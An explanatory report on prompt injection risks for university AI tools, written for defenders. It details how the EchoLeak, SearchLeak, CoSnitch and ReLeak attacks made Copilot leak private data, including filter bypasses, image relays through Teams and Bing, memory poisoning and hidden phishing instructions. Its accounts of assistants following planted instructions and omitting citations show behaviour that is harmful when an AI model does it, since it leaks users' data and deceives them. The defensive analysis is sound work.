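# Prompt injection attacks on university AI tools and how to defend against them

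## How prompt injection works and where universities are exposed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and most campus chatbots. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes it depart from the instructions of its user or its operator (the university or company that runs the tool). The attacker needs no password and usually no programming, since the text can be written in ordinary sentences.

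Prompt injection is a particular concern for universities because their AI tools read text from students, applicants and strangers, and some of these tools can also open private records or change a course site.

### How a chat tool builds its input

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each stored as a number), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Chat software writes everything into one long sequence and gives the model the whole sequence for each reply, even though the chat window looks like a conversation between separate parties.

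OpenAI (2025) published one such layout in full for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. The sequence starts with general settings, followed by the operator's standing instructions (usually called the system prompt) and a list of functions the model may use, and then the user's message. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. If the model needs outside information, it writes a request for one of the functions. The software then pauses the model, runs the function, and adds the result to the sequence as another message. In OpenAI's example, a weather lookup for San Francisco, the result (20 degrees, sunny) joins the same sequence as the instructions and the question, and the model continues from there.

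In retrieval, a tool searches mail, files or web pages and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model processes a retrieved email as tokens, like the rest of that input.

OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict: system settings first, then the operator, the user, the model's own earlier output, and tool results last. A sentence in a retrieved letter is part of a tool result, so it has the lowest rank. But the model learned this ranking in training as a tendency in its predictions, and nothing inside the model checks a sentence's rank before that sentence influences the reply.

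In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models track the labels that mark text as coming from a user, a tool or another source. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a small classifier (a "probe") to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text whose style and label disagreed. Text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label should have registered as tool output, but in one model the probe scored it 88% user and 9% tool. Removing the labels from a conversation made hardly any difference. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels and 83% with none.

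So the label is one weak cue among several, and attackers can still choose the style of their text even though the operator controls the labels. In a laboratory, Ye and colleagues tested 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI tool that can take actions as well as write text) send out secret data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

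### A letter to the financial aid office

In an invented and fairly harmless case, a financial aid office uses an AI assistant to summarise supporting documents. An applicant uploads a letter from a parent's employer confirming a cut in working hours. The letter contains an instruction near the bottom, in small, pale type, for any AI assistant reading the page to report that the applicant's file is complete. A staff member opens the case and asks the assistant for a summary.

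The software starts the sequence with the university's system prompt, which tells the model to summarise documents for staff in a few neutral sentences. It then adds the staff member's request, followed by the text extracted from the letter, including the pale line, under a tool label. Extraction removes the type size and colour, so the line now looks the same as the sentence about working hours. The model begins to predict a summary from input that contains instructions from the university, the staff member and whoever wrote the pale line.

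Often the summary will omit the injected line or mention it as an oddity. Sometimes it will end by stating that the file is complete, and the officer, who asked for a summary to avoid reading the letter, will not request the missing tax form. Nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense. The upload form worked, the file contained no virus, and the model continued the text it was given, as it always does.

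David C describes a similar example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. A recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV asking for an interview.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The line in the letter is an indirect injection because it sits in material that the tool reads for its user, here the aid officer, who doesn't know the line is there. If the applicant had typed the same request into the university's public chatbot, it would have been a direct injection, which comes from the tool's own user.

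Direct prompt injection drew attention first. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The name caught on that September, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed it independently. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) started from examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 did so. It printed the taunt again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

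Real but playful attacks followed within days. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to tweets mentioning remote work. Twitter users got it to reveal its instructions and, as Willison recorded, to threaten to overthrow the president.

In all of these attacks, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. They demonstrated one on a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page changed the model's behaviour even when it was invisible to the user. They also tested applications they had built on GPT-4.

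The delivery routes listed by Greshake and colleagues apply readily to a campus. An attacker can plant text where the assistant will retrieve it, such as a public web page or a shared file, or email it to an office whose assistant sorts the mail. A user can also introduce it unknowingly by pasting a passage from a website into a chat window. The text can be inside an image, or a short injection can instruct the model to fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues write that an attacker could use these injections to steal data, have the assistant present fraudulent links as trustworthy, slant its summaries, or send messages that spread from one mail assistant to the next like a computer worm.

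Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complains. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters in the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. For example, a course tutor's system prompt might allow hints but not answers. A student who persuades the tutor to explain how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it, because the model's maker forbids that in every application. If the student instead persuades it to solve a calculus problem, that is a direct prompt injection, because the instructor forbids giving answers but the model's maker does not.

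Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection this way. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, from the software security group OWASP and the US research organisation MITRE, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues take a middle position and count only those jailbreaks in which the user's text imitates a more trusted role. The definition matters to universities because they buy these products, and Pillar Security (itself a vendor) notes that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean. A tool that refuses every request for dangerous chemistry may still be vulnerable to other attacks and wrongly report the aid file as complete.

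### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a web page asks for a student number and the program inserts the visitor's answer directly into a command, a visitor can type a quotation mark to end the value early and then add their own command, such as one that deletes the whole table. The database then runs text that the programmer meant as data as an instruction.

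Prompt injection sounds like the same problem as SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine treats that text as a value whatever it contains. If a visitor types a command into a student number field, the engine looks for a student with that text as their number and does not run the command.

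In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for a way to give the model its instructions through one channel and the data through another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, and that injections in the data still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post calling the two-channel fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

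In December 2025, David C of the NCSC argued that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. On this argument, a parameterised query works because a database engine already distinguishes commands from values. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. Training it to prioritise instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data, imposes the distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

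The post therefore recommends comparing prompt injection instead to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable", so an organisation has to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack and accept that some risk will remain. If it can't accept that risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

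The NCSC's view is an argument from how the models work and falls short of a proof; the post itself says "may". Training clearly helps. When Ye and colleagues hid a standard injection in a web page and had an agent summarise the page, the attack succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts on most of the models they tested, though it reached 26% on one small model. But when they added text imitating the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. They tested OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on this particular attack. The results still fit the NCSC's view, because the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell reliably where a piece of text came from. It seems safer for a university to plan as though some injections will always get through, unless research proves otherwise.

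### Five kinds of campus tool

How much a successful injection matters depends on what the tool reads and what it can do. Campus tools fall roughly into five kinds.

Public service chatbots answer questions from anyone who visits a university website. The University of Illinois Springfield runs one across its whole site, where students, prospective students, families and the general public can ask about subjects such as admissions and financial aid. The university's web office spent two years developing the chatbot, which answers from official website content. UCLA opened a similar assistant, BruinChat, to students and applicants in August 2025 (Thomas, 2025, *UCLA launches AI-powered virtual assistant for admissions, financial aid questions*).

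Course tutors help students with the material of a particular course. IgniteAI Study Tools is a similar tool in Canvas, Instructure's learning management system (the site where a university keeps its course pages, assignments and grades). Students at the University of Memphis can use it to turn a course's files and pages into flashcards and practice quizzes, according to the university's *Explore IgniteAI in Canvas*. Memphis has it on by default in every course, but instructors can turn it off.

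AI graders read student work and propose marks or comments. The University of Memphis also describes Canvas's Grading Assistance, which drafts feedback and suggests scores for open-ended assignments but leaves the decision to the instructor. These tools read text written by people with a stake in the result, and some students have already tried to exploit that.

Mail and document assistants work across a person's messages and files. The largest campus deployment may be at the University of Manchester (2026), which announced in January that all staff and students would get Microsoft 365 Copilot by the summer. According to the university's *Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout begins for Professional Services colleagues* (2026), professional services staff began to receive it in May, and teaching and research staff in June. ITPro's *Manchester University* gives the total as 65,000 people and the completion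 date as the end of 2026. Researchers have extracted private data from Copilot by sending an email.

Agents inside the learning management system carry out tasks on the course site. The main example is Instructure's IgniteAI Agent for Canvas. A teacher or administrator describes a goal in plain language, and the Agent carries it out through Canvas's programming interfaces, which let software operate the system. It can use more than 500 of them. According to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent availability for admins*, the Agent can create assignments, quizzes and pages, view students' progress and performance data, sort students into groups, grant extensions, post announcements, and draft and send messages to students.

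Instructure also limits what the Agent can do. *What IgniteAI Agent can't do* says that the Agent acts only within the permissions of the person using it and will not modify grades in the gradebook. Instructure's sales page, *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, makes the broader claim that it can do anything the user can do in Canvas, but adds that it acts only on request and checks in with the user at key points. As of spring 2026, the Agent could not read uploaded files or anything outside Canvas, which closes off some routes for indirect injection. However, a university shouldn't count on the file limit lasting, because Instructure lists it among the things the Agent can't do yet. Bulk operations are on the same list, and the sales page now advertises changing due dates across several assignments in one sitting.

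Instructure released the Agent to administrators in January 2026 and to instructors soon after, first in the United States and Latin America. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-30* (2026) announced the release to the rest of the world and identified the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which was by then well over a year old. Since the free trial ended in the summer, Instructure has sold the Agent only in its top tier, Canvas Next.

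Universities differ on whether to enable the Agent. Memphis has enabled it for instructors and administrators. Boise State University had both the Agent and Grading Assistance turned off in live courses in June 2026, according to its *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)*. The technology office at Stevens Institute of Technology chose the cheapest tier, which has no Agent, and leaves the remaining AI features off until an instructor turns them on, according to its *Canvas IgniteAI*.

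Palmer (2026) reports in *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* that Instructure found no AI tools among the 100 external tools that higher education users most often connect to Canvas. The count covers only external tools, so it doesn't measure use of Copilot or of features built into Canvas. Still, it suggests that many universities have time to decide on their defences before most of their teachers depend on AI tools.

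### What is different about a university

A company that gives its staff an AI mail assistant can usually assume that they want it to work properly, so the danger comes from outside. At a university, the user may be the attacker. A student may want an AI course tutor to reveal what the instructor told it to withhold, and a student whose essay is graded by AI has more to gain than anyone from a generous grade. Either student might try to manipulate the tool without serious criminal intent, or without thinking of it as an attack.

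Membership is also large and changes every year. Manchester's 65,000 people include thousands who arrive each autumn without the vetting an employer might do and receive accounts that the university's systems treat as internal. Trusting text from inside the university and distrusting text from outside therefore means trusting many people whom nobody there has met. Applicants complicate this further because they upload documents before they join the university.

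Students write in discussion boards, group pages, shared folders and course inboxes, and AI features read several of these. Even the basic Canvas tier at Stevens includes a tool that summarises discussion threads for instructors and another that translates inbox messages. All of this text is untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the operator or the current user could have written or altered it. It is still untrusted when it comes from an enrolled student on an official course page.

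User permissions also offer less protection in shared spaces. Instructure limits the Agent to its user's permissions, so a student cannot use it to extend a deadline. This limit helps much less if a student's discussion post enters the model's input while a teacher is using the Agent, because the Agent then has the teacher's permissions. Whether the post could change anything would depend on the model and on whether the teacher reads what the Agent proposes before approving it.

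## How mail and document assistants have been made to leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that the University of Manchester is rolling out, answers questions by searching the mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats that its user can open. This is useful to an administrator with ten years of correspondence, but also to an outsider who can get instructions into the material Copilot searches. Between June 2025 and December 2026, two teams of security researchers published six ways to make a Copilot product send private data to an attacker. They named three of these EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and called the other three, as a group, ReLeak.

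All six were researchers' demonstrations on live products. Both teams work for companies that sell security products, so their descriptions of severity deserve some scepticism. One team is at Varonis, and the other, which found EchoLeak, is now at Cato Networks. The flaws are well attested, because Microsoft has since fixed each one.

### From an unread email to an outside server

Four of the six attacks follow the same chain. An outsider sends a member of staff an email containing instructions for the model. When the recipient later asks Copilot an ordinary question, retrieval adds that email to the model's input along with genuine messages and files. The model follows the instructions and writes private information from the rest of its input into its output. That information then leaves through an outward channel, which is any route by which data can get out of the tool.

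An image in an assistant's reply can leak data because its web address can carry extra text. Suppose the address points to the attacker's server and ends with a student's name. When the browser loads the image, it sends the name to that server.

EchoLeak was the first of these attacks on Copilot. Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The group describes it as a zero-click attack, meaning that it works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything, though the victim still has to use Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the team got past Microsoft's defences one at a time.

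The email had no attachment and no virus, so ordinary mail security had little to detect. Microsoft also ran a guard model (a separate model that checks text for signs of an attack) to keep injections away from Copilot. The team got past it by addressing every instruction to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A request to gather project details is normal in an office email. Ravia adds that there are few real injections to train a guard model on, while the possible subjects, tones and languages are practically unlimited.

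Then Copilot had to retrieve the email. It fetches only material that seems relevant to the question, so an email on one subject would rarely come up. The team sent one very long email, divided into sections on different staff topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in each. Retrieval systems commonly split long documents into passages, represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and fetch the passages closest in meaning to the question, so each section gave the email another chance of being retrieved. Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so the team was partly guessing, but the email did come up for questions on various topics.

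The weakness here was that no barrier kept a stranger's email out of the input that held internal documents, although the user's question rarely required the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, classifies this as a violation of least privilege, the rule that a tool gets only the data and actions its current task needs.

Once there, the instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input. The model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, followed them. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation"; in the NCSC's terms, the model was a confused deputy. Neither account mentions any defence at this point beyond the model itself.

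Getting the data out took the most work, because Microsoft had put two defences there. One removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting code that chat tools use. It missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. With that variant, the team had an attack that needed one click. The variant also worked for images, which browsers load without a click.

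The browser still blocked the image because of Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The list left out the attacker's server but included many Microsoft services, so the team searched those for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a candidate in SharePoint, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation. Teams had another that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image through Teams, which fetched it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text.

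Copilot normally cites the emails and files behind an answer, which might have exposed the attack. In the email, the attacker asked the "recipient" not to refer to the message, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its citations. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

EchoLeak could leak anything in the model's input at the time: the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from mail and files, and details such as the user's name and organisation. This was less than everything the user could open, but if a records officer asked Copilot about a student's appeal and Copilot fetched the appeal file to answer, the attack could leak that file.

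Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ravia knows of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips this kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

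Willison, in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier attacks, EchoLeak required no click, and it targeted a system that held an organisation's mail and files behind several layers of defence.

### One click on a genuine Microsoft link

The next two attacks started with a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, the page where staff search their organisation's mail, meetings and files. Like many search pages, it accepted a search phrase in its web address. Copilot treated that phrase as an instruction and carried it out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put a request in a link and send it by email or chat, and the victim only had to click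 it once.

The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so security software that blocks suspicious sites was unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The injection is hard to classify as direct or indirect, because an attacker wrote the text but the model received it where the user's own question belongs. A defence that treats retrieved emails as untrusted would not have applied to it.

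Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web page code in a reply into plain, harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot displays its replies as it writes them, so the browser had already found the image and requested it by then.

The content security policy was again the last obstacle, and the attack again got around it through a permitted Microsoft service. Bing's image search fetches a picture from whatever address it receives, and the attack used it to relay the stolen text, as EchoLeak had used Teams. Ravia's 2025 post had reproduced Copilot's full list of permitted sites, which included Bing.

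In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email, which sometimes contains a login code. The same method could extract the victim's other mail, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. If the victim were a dean or head of admissions, that data would include many other people's records.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, before publication, and administrators didn't need to do anything, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but the numerical severity scores were lower than that rating suggests. The Hacker News lists scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. A security office that prioritizes flaws by score could easily have given SearchLeak a low priority.

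CoSnitch affected a different product, Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis published the attack on 18 August 2026, the day Microsoft fixed the flaw. The Varonis report opens by claiming that the attack takes data "from enterprises", which is confusing because the product is for consumers. Breached.company states that enterprise Copilot was not affected, and the United Nations University (UNU) also treats CoSnitch as a flaw in the consumer product.

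Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot Personal could already fill in a question, which the user then had to submit by pressing Enter. An undocumented setting in the link removed that step. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why skipping the step was impossible. After one click on the link, the attacker's request ran with access to the victim's past chats and any connected accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. It kept running even if the victim closed the page.

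This attack sent the data out by a simpler route. Copilot can fetch a web page to summarise it, and the attacker's request had it fetch an address that contained the stolen text. No image was involved, so the browser's list of permitted sites did not apply. Varonis writes that the fetch looked like any other by Copilot to a network monitor.

A second part of CoSnitch needed no special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions, those instructions could add an entry to Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The entry would influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing the password would not remove it. In one test, the researchers used this to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

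CoSnitch could have exposed university staff through their personal Copilot accounts, for instance a lecturer who kept draft exams in a connected Google Drive. A university's Microsoft 365 licence did not expose it to CoSnitch, but its administrators don't control the settings on a lecturer's personal account and probably don't know it exists.

Microsoft took about eight months to fix this flaw after a report in December 2025. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10, higher than either score for SearchLeak.

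### ReLeak returns to the unread email

On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to the same target a year after EchoLeak. Such attacks can start from documents as well as emails. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had shown in August how a malicious document gave an attacker continuing control of a victim's Copilot conversation.

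Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes three attacks that each begin with an email the victim never opens. Copilot retrieves the email while handling a legitimate request, interprets the instructions in it, and reveals confidential information from internal emails. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection did not stop the attacks.

Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) describes attacks that leaked data in different ways. One used an image in Copilot's reply, and the request for that image passed through Bing to the attacker's server.

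Another attack had Copilot save a file in OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with the stolen text in its address. The user didn't need to open the file, because Microsoft's background processing followed the link. In Cato's tests, the request reached the attacker's server between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, when there was nothing odd on screen for the user to notice.

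The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to write and run small programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic, but the program that Copilot ran sent the data directly to an outside server. A university that relied on this documentation to judge whether the feature was safe would have been misled.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

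### What the fixes closed and what stayed open

| Attack | Product | Click needed | Data within reach | Outward channel | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Anything in the model's input, including retrieved mail and files | Image relayed through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | One | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Image relayed through Bing | Early June 2026 |
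| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal (consumer) | One | Past chats; connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive | Copilot's own web requests | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None | Confidential internal email | Image relayed through Bing; link in a saved file; code that Copilot ran | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft closed every route that the researchers reported, and neither team says that an old route reopened unchanged. But the first step of the attacks looks much the same in the summer of 2026 as in January 2025. More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an outsider's email still entered the model's input alongside private messages, and the model still followed the instructions in it.

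The individual fixes were narrow, as the repeated use of Bing shows. Bing was on the list of permitted sites in 2025, Varonis used it as a relay in SearchLeak, and Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026. By late August, Cato had reported another attack that sent data out through Bing. That attack may or may not have used the same Bing feature, but the June fix evidently did not stop Bing from relaying data.

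This is roughly what we would expect from the NCSC's argument. Microsoft can repair a link filter or a leaky service because each is ordinary software with a definite fault, but nobody has a comparable repair for the model itself. So Microsoft blocks the channels through which data can leave one at a time, while new abilities create new channels. Two of the three ReLeak attacks depended on Copilot doing more than writing a reply. In one it saved a file, and in the other it ran a program.

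*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in saying so. Published attacks are also a poor measure of progress, because researchers publish their successes and nobody counts the emails that Microsoft's defences stopped. For ReLeak, Cato used AI agents to search systematically for weaknesses and refine the attacks. This might mean that Copilot had become harder to attack by hand, or equally that searching had become easier, including for criminals, who can use AI agents too. The published attacks show only that people could still get past the defences at the start of the chain if they worked at it.

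Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after it was reported, eight months for CoSnitch, and between four weeks and three and a half months for each ReLeak attack. During that time, Microsoft knew about the flaws but the universities using its product did not, so they couldn't warn their users, and they had no patch to install. Until a flaw is fixed, universities can use only defences that don't depend on knowing about it, such as keeping outside mail away from the assistant or limiting what it can access.

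### Whether anyone used these flaws

Microsoft told the EchoLeak team that no customers had been affected, according to Ravia. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no public evidence that SearchLeak was being exploited when it was disclosed. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack. According to the body of Faisal's article, Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak, but the article's introduction credits that statement to Microsoft.

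These statements are believable because Microsoft had fixed every flaw by the day its finders published it. To use one against a university, an attacker would have had to discover it independently before the fix.

The statements are weaker as evidence that no such attacker existed. A victim would have had little to report, because EchoLeak made Copilot conceal the email responsible, CoSnitch's requests looked like normal traffic, and, according to Varonis, a change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that security tools would flag. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the servers, while a research company knows only what it has seen. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than "no evidence of exploitation" from Varonis or Cato.

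Some published descriptions make it hard to tell a demonstration from an attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in real use, but their timeline records no exploitation by criminals. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the flaw as directly causing harm, although no one has reported a victim. A university that counts incidents from such databases to assess its risk should check each entry against the report by whoever found the flaw.

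### Phishing emails that also address the assistant

There is firmer evidence that criminals have begun writing instructions for AI assistants, although for a different purpose. On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a real phishing campaign whose emails contained both a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for an assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

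The email that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same mailbox, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message. Security software has trouble inspecting such files, and this one would have led to stolen credentials or malware. If the reader overlooked the message, the hidden instructions could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary, so that the reader would open it.

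This attack takes fewer steps than EchoLeak. The assistant doesn't have to find a secret or send anything out, because the damage happens when a person opens the attachment. Blocking images and outside links in Copilot's replies would not help. The attacker needs only a slightly misleading summary, which is close to what happened in the invented case of the financial aid letter. Busy staff who rely on summaries to decide what to read may well trust the word "urgent" more in the assistant's summary than in a subject line.

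Barracuda's finding shows that someone is trying this attack, but the company did not say how many of these emails it had seen or how widespread the campaign was. It reported no case in which an assistant obeyed the instructions, or in which a person opened the attachment because of a summary. Mascellino lists other examples from Barracuda, also without numbers or outcomes. They include an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task changing a supplier's payment details, and a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to score it ten out of ten.

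*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails designed to manipulate AI-powered email security. Text salting means adding extra text to a message to mislead an automated filter. The emails targeted the filter that decides whether a message reaches the inbox, not an assistant that reads the inbox for its owner, so they should not be counted as attacks on tools like Copilot.

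Campus Technology's *Phishing Attacks Increasingly Exploit Remote Management Tools and AI E-mail Assistants* (2026) reported Barracuda's October finding to university IT staff. Neither that article nor the published accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak name an affected university or document a confirmed case in which a prompt injection stole data through a university's mail assistant.

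## Ranking campus tools by what they read, hold and can do

The Copilot attacks worked because one assistant could read a stranger's email, open private files and reach an outside server. Many campus tools lack at least one of those abilities, so knowing what each tool can do helps a university decide what to fix first.

### Making the inventory

The inventory needs one row for each tool, listing who can write text that the tool will read, what private data it can access, what it can change or send, whose permissions it acts under, and who owns it.

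Whether text should be trusted depends on who can write it, even when it is stored in an internal database. If students can type their own preferred names into their records, those records contain untrusted content. So does an admissions database that applicants fill in through a web form.

For private data, the row should list everything the tool could open, even if it rarely does, including material the university keeps from the tool's own users, such as an answer key. The entry on changing and sending should include even links and images in a reply, as well as anything the tool saves and reads again later.

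An AI tool can get its permissions from the user, from a special account, or from whoever built it. A chatbot that a lecturer builds and runs on their own account might open the lecturer's files for any student who asks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. It advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for.

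The row should also show whether each limit has been tested or is only intended. CourseChat, a campus-run tutor for business courses, retrieves course material only from the student's own courses. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes the system, doesn't claim that its enrolment checks are proven access controls, so listing the tutor as "enrolled students only" in an inventory would overstate what its developers claim.

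The owner should be a named person who can turn the tool off and who will hear when it changes.

A list of central contracts won't include every AI tool. According to Arizona State University's *Product Release Notes* (2025), faculty can add AI projects made with the university's own building tool directly to their Canvas courses. Some AI features come with software the university already has. GMHEC's *Canvas*, a help page from a consortium of Vermont colleges, explains that Discussion Summary is off by default but that anyone with access to a course's settings can turn it on. When a teacher then asks for a summary, Canvas sends all the replies in the discussion to an AI model. So whoever compiles the inventory has to check each course's settings, ask departments what they have bought or built, and review the outside apps people have connected to their university accounts.

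An inventory will still miss some tools. Blackboard, which makes a rival to Canvas, warns that the activity of agents students bring themselves looks identical to normal student activity, and that the platform often can't detect these agents. In *AI Agents*, the University of Missouri System tells staff that campus IT departments may block such tools on university machines, partly because they can reach legally protected student and health data, but this doesn't stop anyone from running them on a personal laptop. For these agents, the best a university can do in an inventory is list the accounts and data they could reach.

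### Willison's lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let a tool leak data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data off. An attacker can easily trick a tool with all three into fetching private data and sending it out.

The rule assumes that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The only dependable protection against data theft is therefore for the tool to lack private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. Without private data there is nothing to steal, and without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give instructions. If the tool has no way to send data out, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the attacker won't receive the data.

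Willison defines the ingredients broadly. An email account counts as a source of untrusted content, and even a link that a user might click counts as an outward channel. He lists 17 cases of the attack on AI products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel, but he says vendors can't protect people who combine tools themselves.

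### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and widens two of its ingredients. An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a due date or a file. A new session starts with an empty input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work alone, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" has to check what it does.

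The rule applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, which hasn't happened yet. Ariel Fogel of OWASP was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

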